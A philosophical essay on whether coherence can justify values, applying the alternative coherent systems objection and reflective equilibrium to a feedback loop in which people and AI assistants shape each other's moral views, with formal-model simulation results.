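# When People and AI Settle on Coherent but Mistaken Values: The Alternative Coherent Systems Objection

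## Coherent values and the loop between people and AI

The alternative coherent systems objection is an argument in epistemology against the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. It holds that incompatible sets of beliefs can fit together equally well. Philosophers developed it with human believers in mind, but it is now relevant to AI too, because companies train AI systems on people's judgments and people then consult those systems when they form new ones. After enough rounds of this, human values and the values built into AI systems could form a coherent whole that everyone endorses but that is far from anything people would have reached by thinking without AI.

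Whether that would be a mistake, and how anyone could tell, depends on how far coherence can justify a set of values. This question is older than AI and starts with a puzzle about reasons.

### The regress of reasons

People usually defend a belief by citing another belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because she believes that today is Tuesday and that Wednesday follows Tuesday. Her two reasons help only if she has some justification for them too. The same is true of moral beliefs. A doctor who thinks her hospital must treat an uninsured patient may appeal to a duty to relieve serious suffering, but someone can then ask what supports that duty. If every belief needs a further belief to support it, nobody ever finishes justifying anything, a problem known as the regress of reasons.

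A few philosophers accept the endless chain, but most want to stop it. *Reflective Equilibrium*, by the philosopher Carl Knight, describes the two main ways to do so. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Descartes wanted these to be self-evident truths, while modern foundationalists often accept something fallible, such as what a person seems to see. Coherentists reject the assumption that support runs in a line. They think that beliefs support each other, like the bricks of an arch, and that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system.

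This looks like arguing in a circle. Someone who backs C with B, B with A, and A with C has given nobody a reason to accept C. Coherentists reply that this complaint wrongly assumes beliefs are justified one at a time. In their view, justification belongs first to the whole system, and single beliefs are justified only as parts of it. Laurence BonJour gave this reply in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. It is a better answer than saying the circle is very large, but critics point out that the system's justification still depends on beliefs that support one another in circles.

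Coherentists also differ in how much they claim. Strong coherentists think coherence is both necessary and sufficient for justification, while more cautious ones think only that it is necessary. Weak foundationalists give coherence a still smaller role. They think it can strengthen beliefs that already have a little credibility from another source, typically observation, but cannot create credibility from nothing. Most influential coherentists have ended up close to weak foundationalism, because they give a special role to beliefs close to experience.

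That retreat is harder in ethics, because philosophers don't agree on a moral counterpart to perception. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coherentism as a minority position among epistemologists that is probably widely accepted only in moral epistemology. So ethics relies on coherence more than other fields do, even though it has less to fall back on if coherence turns out to be insufficient.

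### Coherence is more than consistency

A set of beliefs is consistent if its members don't contradict each other. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that two plus two is four, and that tomorrow is Wednesday are consistent but not coherent, because they have nothing to do with one another. The beliefs that Moe is wincing, that he is squealing, that he is yelling "that hurts", and that he is in pain are coherent. None of them follows logically from the others, but the belief that he is in pain explains the other three, and they are evidence for it.

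The same difference applies to values. A woman may value punctuality, oppose inheritance tax and think that people should visit their parents, without any of these views bearing on the others. Or she may believe that animal suffering matters, that factory farms cause a great deal of it, and that she ought to eat less meat. The first two beliefs support the third, and if she came to doubt the third, she would have to reconsider the first two.

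Coherence comes in degrees, and BonJour listed what raises and lowers it. A coherent system must be logically consistent. It is more coherent if its probabilities are consistent and there are many strong inferential connections among its beliefs. It is less coherent if it splits into subsystems with few connections between them, or contains anomalies that nothing in it explains. BonJour said little about how to weigh these factors against each other, so it can be unclear which of two systems is more coherent when one has more connections and the other has fewer anomalies. When philosophers call two systems equally coherent, they are usually making a rough comparison.

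Modern coherentists mostly offer a theory of justification, not of truth. The stronger doctrine, that coherence makes a belief true, would absurdly make "I am a coffee cup" true because it coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh seven ounces".

### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method for making moral beliefs cohere comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999; first published in 1971). Nelson Goodman had proposed a similar method for logic in the 1950s, in which people test rules of inference against the particular inferences they accept, and test those inferences against the rules. Rawls applied the idea to ethics and called its goal reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after she has adjusted each to the other.

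She starts only from her considered judgments, which Rawls describes as those made under conditions that favour getting the answer right. She is reasonably well informed, is not upset or frightened, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also lets her drop judgments in which she has little confidence. Some philosophers object to this because a hesitant judgment may be the one that most deserves consideration. Knight gives the example of someone on the far right who feels slightly drawn to equality, but without confidence. Filtering for confidence would discard that judgment and keep the rest of the person's views.

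An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* illustrates the method with an example about medical care. Many people begin with the judgment that doctors should not ration treatment by race or by age, since both look like morally irrelevant traits. One principle that covers both is that doctors should never ration care by a trait people did not choose. But everyone ages, while people do not change race. A rule that gives old people less of some treatment treats everyone the same in the end if a society keeps it across whole lifetimes, which is never true of a racial rule. The principle now looks too crude, and a better one might forbid rationing that creates inequalities between people over their whole lives. Those who accept the new principle may have to revise their judgment about age and conclude that rationing by age could be acceptable under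 some conditions. They keep their judgment about race and have a clearer reason for it.

People also revise principles to fit their judgments. Suppose a hospital proposes to refuse pain relief to everyone over eighty. The new principle seems to permit this, because everyone who lives that long faces the same refusal. Most people would reject the proposal outright and amend the principle, perhaps by exempting basic care. They go back and forth between principles and judgments until they feel no further pressure to change either. Any judgment can be revised in the process. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, as fixed points only provisionally.

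So far the person in the example has reached only a narrow reflective equilibrium. She has found principles that fit her existing judgments, after adjusting both a little. A utilitarian and a libertarian can each do this and remain as far apart as before. Rawls thought the interesting version for moral philosophy was wide reflective equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and societies. In the medical case she would ask what a utilitarian would say about age rationing, whether an old woman is in every relevant sense the same person as the young one who benefited from the rule, and what happens to people who die before the rule could balance out. She might finish with a view quite unlike the one she started with. Rawls admits that nobody can examine every possible principle and argument, so in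 practice people can only approach wide equilibrium.

Norman Daniels, who did much to develop wide reflective equilibrium, added a restriction that Knight calls the independence constraint. The background theories must get some of their support from judgments other than those that support the principles. Otherwise the person is counting the same judgments twice, and her equilibrium only appears to be wide.

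Rawls also raised a doubt about his own method, which was that the judgments people start from, or "the course of reflection itself", might affect the views they settle on. He thought it useless to speculate about this. Leaving the question open may be tolerable when one philosopher is reflecting alone, but it is less so when a few companies' products take part in the reflection of millions of people.

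### The loop

People and AI systems influence each other. One main way people influence AI is through training on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also write principles for how an assistant should behave and use them in training. Users influence AI through their conversations with it. An assistant with a memory can draw on what a user said last month, and stored conversations can become training material for later models. So the moral judgments of raters, developers and users all influence what the assistant says.

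AI influences people's values most visibly through advice, as when someone asks whether she owes her brother a loan and gets an answer with reasons. Drafts probably matter as much. A person who asks for a letter to her school board, edits two sentences and signs it has put her name to a way of seeing the issue that she did not work out herself. Framing is harder to notice. An assistant that begins every answer about elderly care with the cost puts that consideration first without arguing for it. Researchers have started to measure such effects. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), for example, reports a temporary shift in people's value priorities.

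*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a cycle in which large language models, the systems behind today's chat assistants, learn values from human data, influence people's opinions in conversation, and then learn from the opinions they have influenced. Here, "the loop" refers to this cycle.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model the loop mathematically. V is a user's values and M is her assistant's picture of them, each represented as a position in a space of possible values. At every step, M changes by λ(V − M), where λ is how fast the assistant learns, and V changes by α(M − V), where α is how strongly the assistant influences her. For example, on a single scale with V at 0.2, M at 0.6, λ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, one step moves V to 0.24 and M to 0.4. In the full model, other people and her own experience also influence her. Without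 those influences, V and M stop changing once they are equal, wherever on the scale that happens.

Such a resting place is a joint equilibrium: human values and the values built into AI systems agree, and neither causes the other to change. The model also allows for what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They assume that people use an assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values suit the world. A user and her assistant can then agree closely and keep relying on each other even as their values cease to suit the conditions around them. The modellers stipulate which values suit those conditions and disclaim any ethical verdict, so the model leaves open which values are right.

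### Agreement without a verdict

The loop can change judgments in the medical example in two ways. In the first, assistants point out that everyone ages and nobody changes race. People check the argument, find it good, and revise their judgment about rationing by age. Their new judgments go into the feedback that trains the next models. In the second, assistants keep mentioning cost first when the patient is old, without anyone offering an argument for doing so. Users grow used to the emphasis, raters begin to prefer answers that share it, and later models emphasize cost even more. Eventually someone proposes a principle that fits the emphasis people have already come to accept.

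Both histories can end in a joint equilibrium, and even in the same view about age. The second is a case of joint drift, meaning that the loop, rather than better reasons or better information, changes both sets of values. Real changes would presumably mix the two, resulting partly from a sound argument and partly from repetition. But a survey that asked people and AI systems what they now believe, and whether they endorse it, could get identical answers after either history.

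Reflective equilibrium does not obviously catch the difference. A judgment formed under an assistant's influence can still be a considered judgment, because a person may hold it calmly, with good information and no stake in the answer. Defenders of the wide method can reply, as Knight notes, that psychology belongs among the background theories, so someone who learns about framing effects can correct for them. That seems right, but she has to know that the framing happened. If she also relies on the assistant for her list of rival principles and objections, its influence extends to the materials she would use to check for it.

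We can compare the result with unassisted reflection, the moral thinking people would have done, alone and together, without AI systems. This clarifies what it means to worry that people have ended up with values they would not otherwise have reached, but it does not settle whether they are worse off. Without AI they might never have met the argument about ageing, and human reflection has faults of its own. Knight cites a study in which professional philosophers' judgments shifted with the order and framing of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A difference from what unassisted reflection would have produced might be a loss, or it might be the result of learning.

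If the loop produces coherent values that people and AI systems both endorse, what more is needed for those values to count as an improvement?

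## The argument that coherence cannot single out the right values

Imagine two societies, one on an island and one in a valley. In both, many old people have children who have moved away, and companies have started selling AI companions that talk with lonely parents every evening and tell them "I love you." At first, people in both places agree that love matters in care, that comfort is good whoever gives it, and that it is wrong to deceive people about whether they are loved.

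These judgments soon conflict. Suppose a widower of eighty-four wrongly believes that his AI companion loves him, and his evenings are much happier than before. The judgment about comfort supports leaving things as they are, while the one about deception supports telling him the truth. People can cite the judgment about love for either side, because he feels loved but isn't.

The islanders relax their judgment about deception. They think of a nurse who tells a man with dementia that his late wife will be along soon, and conclude that deceiving someone is wrong only if it leaves them worse off. They then take "love matters in care" to mean that old people should feel loved. The valley people restrict their judgment about comfort. They think of a wife who takes comfort in her unfaithful husband's lies, and conclude that comfort is good only if it would survive the truth. They let companions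 play cards and give reminders about pills, but forbid them to profess affection. They also give workers paid leave to visit their parents.

Ten years later, both societies are content and their values are consistent. Each also has an explanation of where the other went wrong. The islanders think the valley people leave old people lonely because of a moral scruple, and the valley people think the islanders have found an easy way to stop visiting them.

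### The objection and its premises

The case illustrates the alternative coherent systems objection, which in its general form runs as follows.

1. If coherence is sufficient for justification, every belief in a sufficiently coherent system is justified.
2. For any coherent system there could be another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it.
3. So if coherence is sufficient for justification, people could be equally justified in accepting either of two incompatible systems.
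4. Two incompatible systems cannot both be wholly true, and justification is supposed to be a guide to truth.
5. So coherence is not sufficient for justification.

Even if coherence cannot single out the right values, it may be necessary for them, so someone can accept the argument and still think that incoherent values need fixing.

Someone who compares two equally coherent systems, with only coherence to go on, has no reason to choose either. A coherentist might reply that equally justified people disagree all the time, as when two detectives who have seen different clues reasonably suspect different people. But someone who hears from both detectives can pool their clues, while the person comparing the two systems has no such evidence to combine.

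The number of rival systems also matters. If only two systems are maximally coherent, coherence still rules out a great deal. Critics of coherentism usually have in mind the possibility that any claim at all belongs to some equally coherent system, in which case coherence rules out nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as a variation on the isolation objection, which says that a system could be coherent and have no contact with reality. The two are worth distinguishing, because the isolation objection would apply even if there were only one coherent system, since that system might still be fiction. The alternative systems objection can apply even to people who are in contact with reality, such as the islanders and the valley people, who both know plenty of lonely parents and may agree on every fact about them. More contact with reality would settle their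 dispute only if the facts favoured one side.

The isolation objection is also harder to state in ethics, because philosophers disagree about whether there is a moral reality to be in contact with. The alternative systems objection doesn't depend on settling that dispute. The two societies give incompatible answers about what to do for the widower, and his family still has to decide how to act.

### BonJour's answer and his retreat

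BonJour tried to answer the objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), the main modern defence of coherentism. He began with beliefs that people don't infer from anything, which he called cognitively spontaneous. For example, someone glances out of the window and finds herself believing that it is raining. Under his Observation Requirement, a system of beliefs about the world must treat some kinds of spontaneous belief as reliable, so that people can in principle check its claims by observation.

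The woman at the window meets the requirement if she also believes that what she seems to see in daylight is usually there, and has a record of such beliefs to support this. BonJour gave the belief about rain no credibility of its own, so he still counted as a coherentist. But she keeps forming new spontaneous beliefs, and some may not fit her other beliefs.

BonJour then argued that what matters is coherence over the long run, in a system that somebody actually holds. A novelist can invent a rival system, but nobody lives by it, and anyone who tried would soon form beliefs that contradicted it. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes BonJour's conclusion that critics could no longer claim that there would always be indefinitely many rival systems. They could claim only that there might possibly be two, or more doubtfully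 several, that coherence could not decide between. BonJour called this "a very weak objection" and doubted that it troubled coherentism more than other theories.

Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli cites, objected that BonJour had forgotten the skeptic, who says that no theory of justification succeeds. A problem that affects every theory equally still supports the skeptic's view. Hauptli adds that BonJour promised only "at least apparent input" from the world, but that answering the objection would take real input.

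Susan Haack made this criticism precise. *Reply to BonJour* (Haack 1997) explains that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous. It might require only that people believe that some of their beliefs come from experience. A coherentist can accept that, but people could hold that belief even if it were false. Or it might require that some of their beliefs actually come from experience. That would guarantee input, but justification would then depend on something other than how beliefs relate to one another, so the theory would no longer be coherentist. *Coherentism Discomposed* had already set out this dilemma in 1992.

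In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), BonJour agreed, writing that the alternative coherent systems objection "recurs all over again". If it is enough for a system to include the belief that spontaneous beliefs occur and support it, then any rival system can include the same belief about itself. In 1985 he had said that the expected spontaneous beliefs would not really occur in an invented system. But a person needs direct awareness of her own mind to know which beliefs she actually has, which a coherentist can't appeal to. She has to judge even her beliefs about her own beliefs by how well they cohere with the rest. BonJour conceded that thoroughgoing coherentism was untenable, though he still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component.

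Staying coherent for a long time doesn't rule out rival systems either. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, van Cleve points out that someone who trusts his fantasies may find that his later fantasies keep fitting with them, especially if he has a one-track mind.

The nearest moral counterpart to a spontaneous observation is probably an immediate reaction to a case. An islander who sees the widower laughing with his companion feels glad, and a visitor from the valley feels uneasy. Neither infers anything. But people who have lived by a principle for ten years have probably learned to react in line with it, so each society's reactions will keep confirming its principles. BonJour's conditions exclude the novelist's invention but would admit both societies' systems, because real people hold them, both have lasted, and new reactions keep coming in.

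Facts could still give a reason to prefer one of the two. If parents with affectionate companions dropped their friends and became depressed, the islanders' own concern for comfort would count against the practice. But if the facts favored neither, a moral version of BonJour's test would provide no further way to choose between them.

### From beliefs to moral judgments

Weak foundationalists would say that the judgments people start with have a little credibility of their own, but in ethics it is hard to say why. Knight reports that Richard Brandt raised this difficulty in 1979, when he argued that nobody had given a reason to think that people's initial confidence in a moral belief matches how credible the belief is. People can say a good deal about why eyesight is usually reliable in daylight, but it is less clear how the islanders could explain why their sense that comfort is good should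 be reliable. If it isn't, adjusting their other judgments to fit it may only produce a coherent fiction.

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the more vivid example of someone who holds, as a considered judgment, that killing people at random is morally required. He could be calm, well informed and disinterested, so Rawls's conditions would not exclude the judgment. Requiring his beliefs to be coherent would not necessarily exclude it either. A third society that thought old people's loneliness didn't matter would reach coherence more easily than the islanders or the valley people, because it would have less to reconcile.

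Other critics accept the starting judgments but doubt that reflection leads from them to a single set of values. Knight cites D. W. Haslett, who argued in 1987 that one person can have several equilibria available at once, because she can fit her principles and judgments together in different ways. The two societies illustrate this, since they began with the same judgments. Any member could have reached either society's values, depending on whether she thought first of the nurse or of the unfaithful husband.

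David Copp objected in 1985 that the method's standard of justification shifts with a person's views. She can change her mind when none of the relevant facts have changed, and her new view will then be the one in equilibrium. If the islanders came to think in another ten years that children need not visit at all, and adjusted their other views to match, the method would justify that view as much as it justifies their current one.

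### Replies from Scanlon and the pluralists

T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender of reflective equilibrium, thinks critics pay too much attention to the initial judgments and too little to how people revise them. Knight adds that Brandt's complaint fits narrow reflective equilibrium better than wide, since the initial judgments barely change in the narrow version. Someone who has tested her views against rival theories does seem better able to defend them than someone who hasn't.

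Defenders also resist screening out bad judgments in advance. This would require a criterion for bad judgments, which would itself be a moral or epistemological view that people ought to examine along with everything else. Knight likens the man who is committed to random killing to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism. The scientist may follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, but few people would blame the scientific method for them.

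The comparison is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry. The creationist's colleagues can point to fossils, which exist whatever he believes, while the man's critics can point to other people's moral judgments, which he will say are mistaken.

I think Scanlon's answer to the problem of conflicting equilibria is more helpful, because he denies that reaching equilibrium proves much. Someone can search conscientiously, with good information, and still not be justified in accepting the principles she ends up with. When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon wants them to find where their reasoning diverged. Perhaps they started with different judgments or considered different principles, or one of them revised a judgment that the other kept. At each point they can ask who made the better decision and whether they would now change their minds.

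The islanders and the valley people could look for the point where they diverged, and would quickly find it. The islanders relied on the case of the nurse, and the valley people on the case of the husband. The husband's case might well shake an islander who had never thought about it, and some disagreements would probably end there. But the islanders will judge his case after ten years of thinking that harmless deception is fine. They may say that his wife suffers only if she finds out. The valley people may say that the nurse is making the best of a sad situation and that nobody should build a care system on her example. Each society could retrace its steps honestly and conclude that it had chosen well.

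Scanlon replies that if people examine both equilibria and find no fault in the decisions behind either, they can conclude that both are justified. He regards this as pluralism, though critics call it relativism. Judging that two views are equally justified is as objective as judging that one is better, just as a contest judge can fairly declare a tie.

This verdict seems reasonable for the two societies, since comfort and honesty both matter and thoughtful people weigh them differently. A pluralist can also say that moving from one justified view to another need not be a loss. That makes joint drift between the two look less alarming, even if people might resent how it happened.

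Pluralists don't usually claim that every equilibrium is justified. They would exclude a society that thinks loneliness doesn't matter, even though its values are as coherent as any other society's. They therefore need something besides coherence to decide which equilibria are acceptable, and so accept the objection's conclusion that coherence is not sufficient.

Rawls made a more modest claim for reflective equilibrium, which Knight quotes him describing as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Knight argues that such truths, if they exist, are compatible with drifting equilibria, because a belief can become better justified for a person without getting closer to the truth. This defends the method as a way for someone to put her views in order, but it doesn't much help a person who wants to know whether her society's new values are better than its old ones.

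### Whether truths about value form a system

So far both sides have assumed that the right values, if there are any, would be coherent. Matthieu Queloz questions this in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). Many people hope that language models can fill gaps and correct errors in their training data because truths about the world are connected and consistent with one another. A false date for a battle, for example, will conflict with the dates of related treaties, letters and burials. Queloz argues that philosophers have strong reasons to doubt that truths about value are connected and consistent in the same way. If they aren't, a model can't rely on coherence to find them or to correct errors about them, and people will have to do more of the practical thinking themselves.

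On this view, both societies may have gone wrong by giving up judgments to make their values fit together. The widower's comfort may be a real good and deceiving him a real wrong, with no principle that explains away either. A family that kept all three original judgments might let him keep the companion and feel uneasy every time they visited. This would not be a contradiction, since an act can be good in one way and wrong in another. But the family's values would have fewer connections and leave more unexplained than those of either society, so they would be less coherent by BonJour's criteria.

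The objection is that there are too many coherent systems to choose from. Queloz's argument raises a different doubt, that the best set of values might not be among the most coherent ones. He may be wrong about ethics, and many moral philosophers still hope for a unified theory. But anyone who treats growing coherence as a sign of moral progress is assuming that he is wrong.

### The objection applied to the loop

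Now suppose the islanders also ask AI assistants for advice about their parents, and companies train the assistants on the islanders' ratings and conversations. The alternative coherent systems objection then becomes an argument about joint equilibria. Definitions or possible cases are enough to support some of its premises, which are logical, but others are empirical and could turn out false.

1. **Logical.** Some incompatible sets of values are equally coherent, and people and AI systems could share any one of them.
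2. **Logical.** In every joint equilibrium, people and AI systems agree and neither pushes the other to change.
3. **Empirical.** From the same starting judgments, the loop can reach more than one joint equilibrium.
4. **Empirical.** Something other than better reasons or better information can determine which one it reaches.
5. **Empirical.** People in a joint equilibrium may have little outside input left with which to check it.
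6. So people may reach a joint equilibrium that is no improvement, and its coherence, agreement and stability will not tell them so.

The logical premises are enough to show that coherence and agreement don't guarantee improvement, and the empirical premises make this a practical concern. If the loop always ended in the same place wherever it began, rival equilibria would be only theoretical, though that one place could still be bad. If reasons alone decided between the end points, the process would deserve much more trust. Path dependence is worrying because something trivial could decide where the loop ends. For example, the island's most popular assistant may have mentioned the nurse before the husband because its developers had tested it on questions about dementia.

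Coherence is evidence of improvement over joint drift only if improvement is more likely to produce it. People who reason well may tend to end up with coherent values, but joint drift may be at least as likely to produce them, since the loop could bring people and assistants to the same view about rationing by age with or without a good argument.

BonJour's reply is less useful here than it was against the novelist example. He could set aside invented systems because nobody held them, but people do hold the values in a joint equilibrium and may keep holding them for years.

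### An adviser that learns from the person it advises

One person reflecting alone can also arrive at coherent but mistaken values. The easiest way to see what the loop adds is to ask when agreement is good evidence. Van Cleve discusses a formula by Michael Huemer for witnesses who agree. Suppose two witnesses each report the last digit of a number plate, and each is right only 30% of the time. If they answer independently and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, both will be right 9% of the time and both will give the same wrong digit about 5.4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 62% of the time, which makes their agreement fairly good evidence even though each witness is unreliable alone.

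But the witnesses must not collude. If the second always repeats what the first says, the chance that they are right stays at 30%. Even partial copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. On the same assumptions, if the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently, agreement raises the chance only to about 34%. If the second copies one time in ten, the chance is about 48%, compared with 62% when the witnesses are fully independent.

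An assistant trained on people's judgments is partly like a witness who copies other witnesses. Suppose a woman on the island suspects that her father's companion is good for him. She asks an assistant, which agrees and gives reasons. Its answer was partly shaped by thousands of islanders who rated similar answers, and their ratings were partly shaped by earlier assistants. She may feel that she has two sources when she has something closer to one. In the number plate example, there is a right answer, and the witnesses do better than chance at finding it. Brandt would say that nobody has shown that either condition holds for moral judgments. So the figures show only how quickly copying can make agreement worthless as evidence, not how reliable real assistants are.

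A book doesn't have this problem. *A Theory of Justice* may persuade a valley woman who reads it, but its text stays the same however many readers come to disagree with it. Her friends do change their minds when she argues with them, as assistants might. But each friend talks to a few dozen people and draws on her own experience, while one model may advise millions.

Scale also affects who is left to disagree. The valley is useful to the islanders because it shows them that people can start where they did and reach different values. Now suppose one company supplies both places with an assistant trained on their pooled feedback. The islanders are more numerous, so the assistant favors their views, and after some years the valley adopts them. An observer might take this convergence as a sign that the islanders were right. The valley's old system would be just as coherent as before, but few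 people would be left who could argue for it from conviction.

Assistants can also make it easy to increase coherence. Under BonJour's criteria, a system becomes more coherent as people find more inferential connections among its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that larger systems will therefore tend to score higher because they have room for more connections. In a few seconds, an assistant can give one person five arguments that harmless deception fits with respect for the elderly, and give another person five arguments that it doesn't. Both societies could become steadily more coherent in this way without learning anything. Counting connections per belief would correct for size, but not for how easily an assistant can produce connections.

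### Proposals that rely on mutual adjustment

Some writers want to make this kind of adjustment the basis for aligning AI systems with human values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium, but warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. For example, a compromise between the island and the valley might look balanced but satisfy neither.

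The philosopher Matthew Brophy develops the idea furthest. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), he compares reflective equilibrium with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. He thinks the two are similar, but only partly, because reflective equilibrium also lets people revise the principles, and he describes the constitutions that companies use as largely fixed. He wants people to be able to rewrite a model's constitution in response to its troubling answers.

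Brophy recognizes that there can be several equilibria, and replies that people can compare them as scientists compare theories, by their explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. This would help if the two societies disagreed about whether companions make parents lonelier, but less if they agreed, because explanatory power in ethics depends on which judgments need explaining. After ten years the societies' judgments differ, and the islanders' principle explains the islanders' judgments very well.

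His safeguards are more promising. He wants developers to test principles against background theories from fields like psychology and law, which should have independent support. He also proposes consulting people who are often left out, publishing the reasoning behind a constitution, and trying out several constitutions for different groups. This last proposal would directly address the problem of the disappearing valley, if the groups stayed different enough to learn from one another.

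Outside theories help only to the extent that they are independent of the values they are used to check. Brophy concedes that a model's constitution is a set of instructions from its designers and has no independent verification. The psychology could also lose its independence if researchers measured wellbeing on the island with questionnaires that an assistant had drafted, and counted feeling loved as being loved.

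Two-way revision can both help and harm for a similar reason. A constitution that nobody can change may preserve its authors' mistakes, but it also records what people thought before the assistants arrived. If companies revise it whenever users and models both find it unconvincing, it can drift along with the views of those users and models.

Reviewers could also look for coherence that people have achieved by leaving things out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls this "pathological coherence" and suggests asking whether a case for an AI system's safety excludes awkward facts or fails to take other explanations seriously. There is some reason to expect such gaps to be noticeable. *Understanding* (2026) quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's reply that confabulated coherence is harder to achieve than philosophers imagine,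 because people usually have to ignore what they know about how they came by their beliefs. An islander would have found such a gap if she had wondered why her society stopped minding deception just as the companions went on sale. But she would have to think of the question first, and she might then rely on her assistant to answer it.

Training on human feedback typically uses a reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer. To monitor the process, Brophy also proposes comparing these predictions with fresh human ratings and treating a growing gap as a sign that the system is out of equilibrium. This should detect a model that has moved away from the people it serves. But it would miss a case where people and the model had moved together, because the gap would be close to zero, as it would be on the island and in the valley.

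## How many end points reflection has in formal models

The argument about joint equilibria includes the empirical premise that the same starting judgments can lead to more than one end point. The island and the valley illustrate this, but invented cases can't show how common it is. Since 2021, a few philosophers have tried to find out by modeling reflective equilibrium in computer programs and counting the end points. None of their simulations includes an AI system, but they show how many end points coherence allows before an assistant has any influence.

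### Scoring a set of views

Much of this work uses a model from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021). A topic in the model is a fixed list of sentences and their negations. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A fixed stock of arguments determines which sentences follow from which, and it can include arguments that are valid only if some background theory is true.

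The person starts with her initial commitments, C0, and adopts the theory that scores best with them. Then she keeps the theory and adopts whichever commitments score best with it. She goes back and forth until neither step changes anything. The score is:

Z = αA·A(C,T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C|C0)

The three weights αA, αS and αF add up to one, and each of the other terms is at most one. A(C,T), or account, is high when her theory implies all of her commitments and little else. It falls with every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and, by less, with every implication she hasn't accepted. S(T), or systematicity, is high when a few principles imply a lot. F(C|C0), or faithfulness, falls with every initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, but new commitments don't lower it. In all three terms the model squares the shortfall before subtracting it from one, so large misfits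 lower a term disproportionately more than small ones.

The score never falls from one step to the next, and there are finitely many possible states, so the process always stops. It doesn't always stop at the best state, because the person revises only her theory or only her commitments at each step. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, a full equilibrium, where the score is the highest possible and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

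### Giving up a judgment about trolleys

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with three judgments about killing one person to save five. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The example also includes one general principle, that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about the switch.

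Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10, and with these weights the person gives up her judgment about the switch. Under the model's formulas, adopting the general principle with her judgments unchanged scores 0.942. A theory that lists her three judgments as separate principles fits them better but scores only 0.909, because three principles are less systematic than one. She therefore adopts the general principle and then reconsiders her commitments. Accepting the principle and keeping all three judgments scores 0.966, while accepting it and reversing her judgment about the switch scores 0.994, and no other state scores higher.

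She could also have reached a consistent view by keeping all three judgments as principles and rejecting the general one, which scores 0.913. Her theory fits her commitments perfectly in both views, so their scores differ only in the other two terms. Reversing one judgment lowers her score by a sixteenth of the weight on faithfulness, while having three principles instead of one lowers it by a quarter of the weight on systematicity. Keeping the judgment about the switch therefore scores higher only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. Another set of weights that Freivogel tried, 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, narrowly meets this condition, and there keeping all three judgments scores 0.975 and giving one up scores 0.9725.

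Her judgments and the arguments are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. It's unclear how they should be set. Beisbart and colleagues consider that the weights might be part of the method, depend on the topic, or be up to each person. In the last case, two people who agree on every judgment and every argument can finish with different views because one of them cares more about simplicity.

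A real philosopher would probably look for a subtler principle, perhaps one that treats diverting a threat differently from using a person to stop it. The person in the model can't do this because the sentences are fixed in advance.

### One starting point, several end points

Even with fixed weights, there can be ties. In another example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7 from a set of seven. Sentence 1 would explain 3, 4 and 5 but rules out 6. Sentence 2 would explain 5, 6 and 7 but rules out 4. She can't accept both 1 and 2, and because they are symmetrical, she has no reason to prefer either. The program picks at random, so she ends up either with sentence 1, having given up 6 and 7, or with sentence 2, having given up 3 and 4. The islanders and the valley people were in much the same position.

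To see how often this happens, Freivogel generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentences, their negations and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content. He ran the process from two random starting points in each structure, for 26,000 starting points in all. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one. The other 23% led to two or more, depending on how the program broke ties. Of his figures, this is the most relevant to the two societies because they also began with the same judgments.

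The share of setups with more than one end point is higher on a looser count. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model with a broad range of weights, whereas Freivogel had earlier picked his weights because they often led to full equilibria. The chapter *General Ensemble Properties* reports that 58% of setups had more than one best-scoring state, and that the average was about five. This count includes states in which theory and commitments don't match exactly, and states that the process might never reach.

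These two percentages make it hard to dismiss multiple end points as a rare accident, but neither is an estimate of how often real moral reflection could reach more than one. Freivogel and Cacean warn that the results depend too much on the setup to support general conclusions about how well the models perform.

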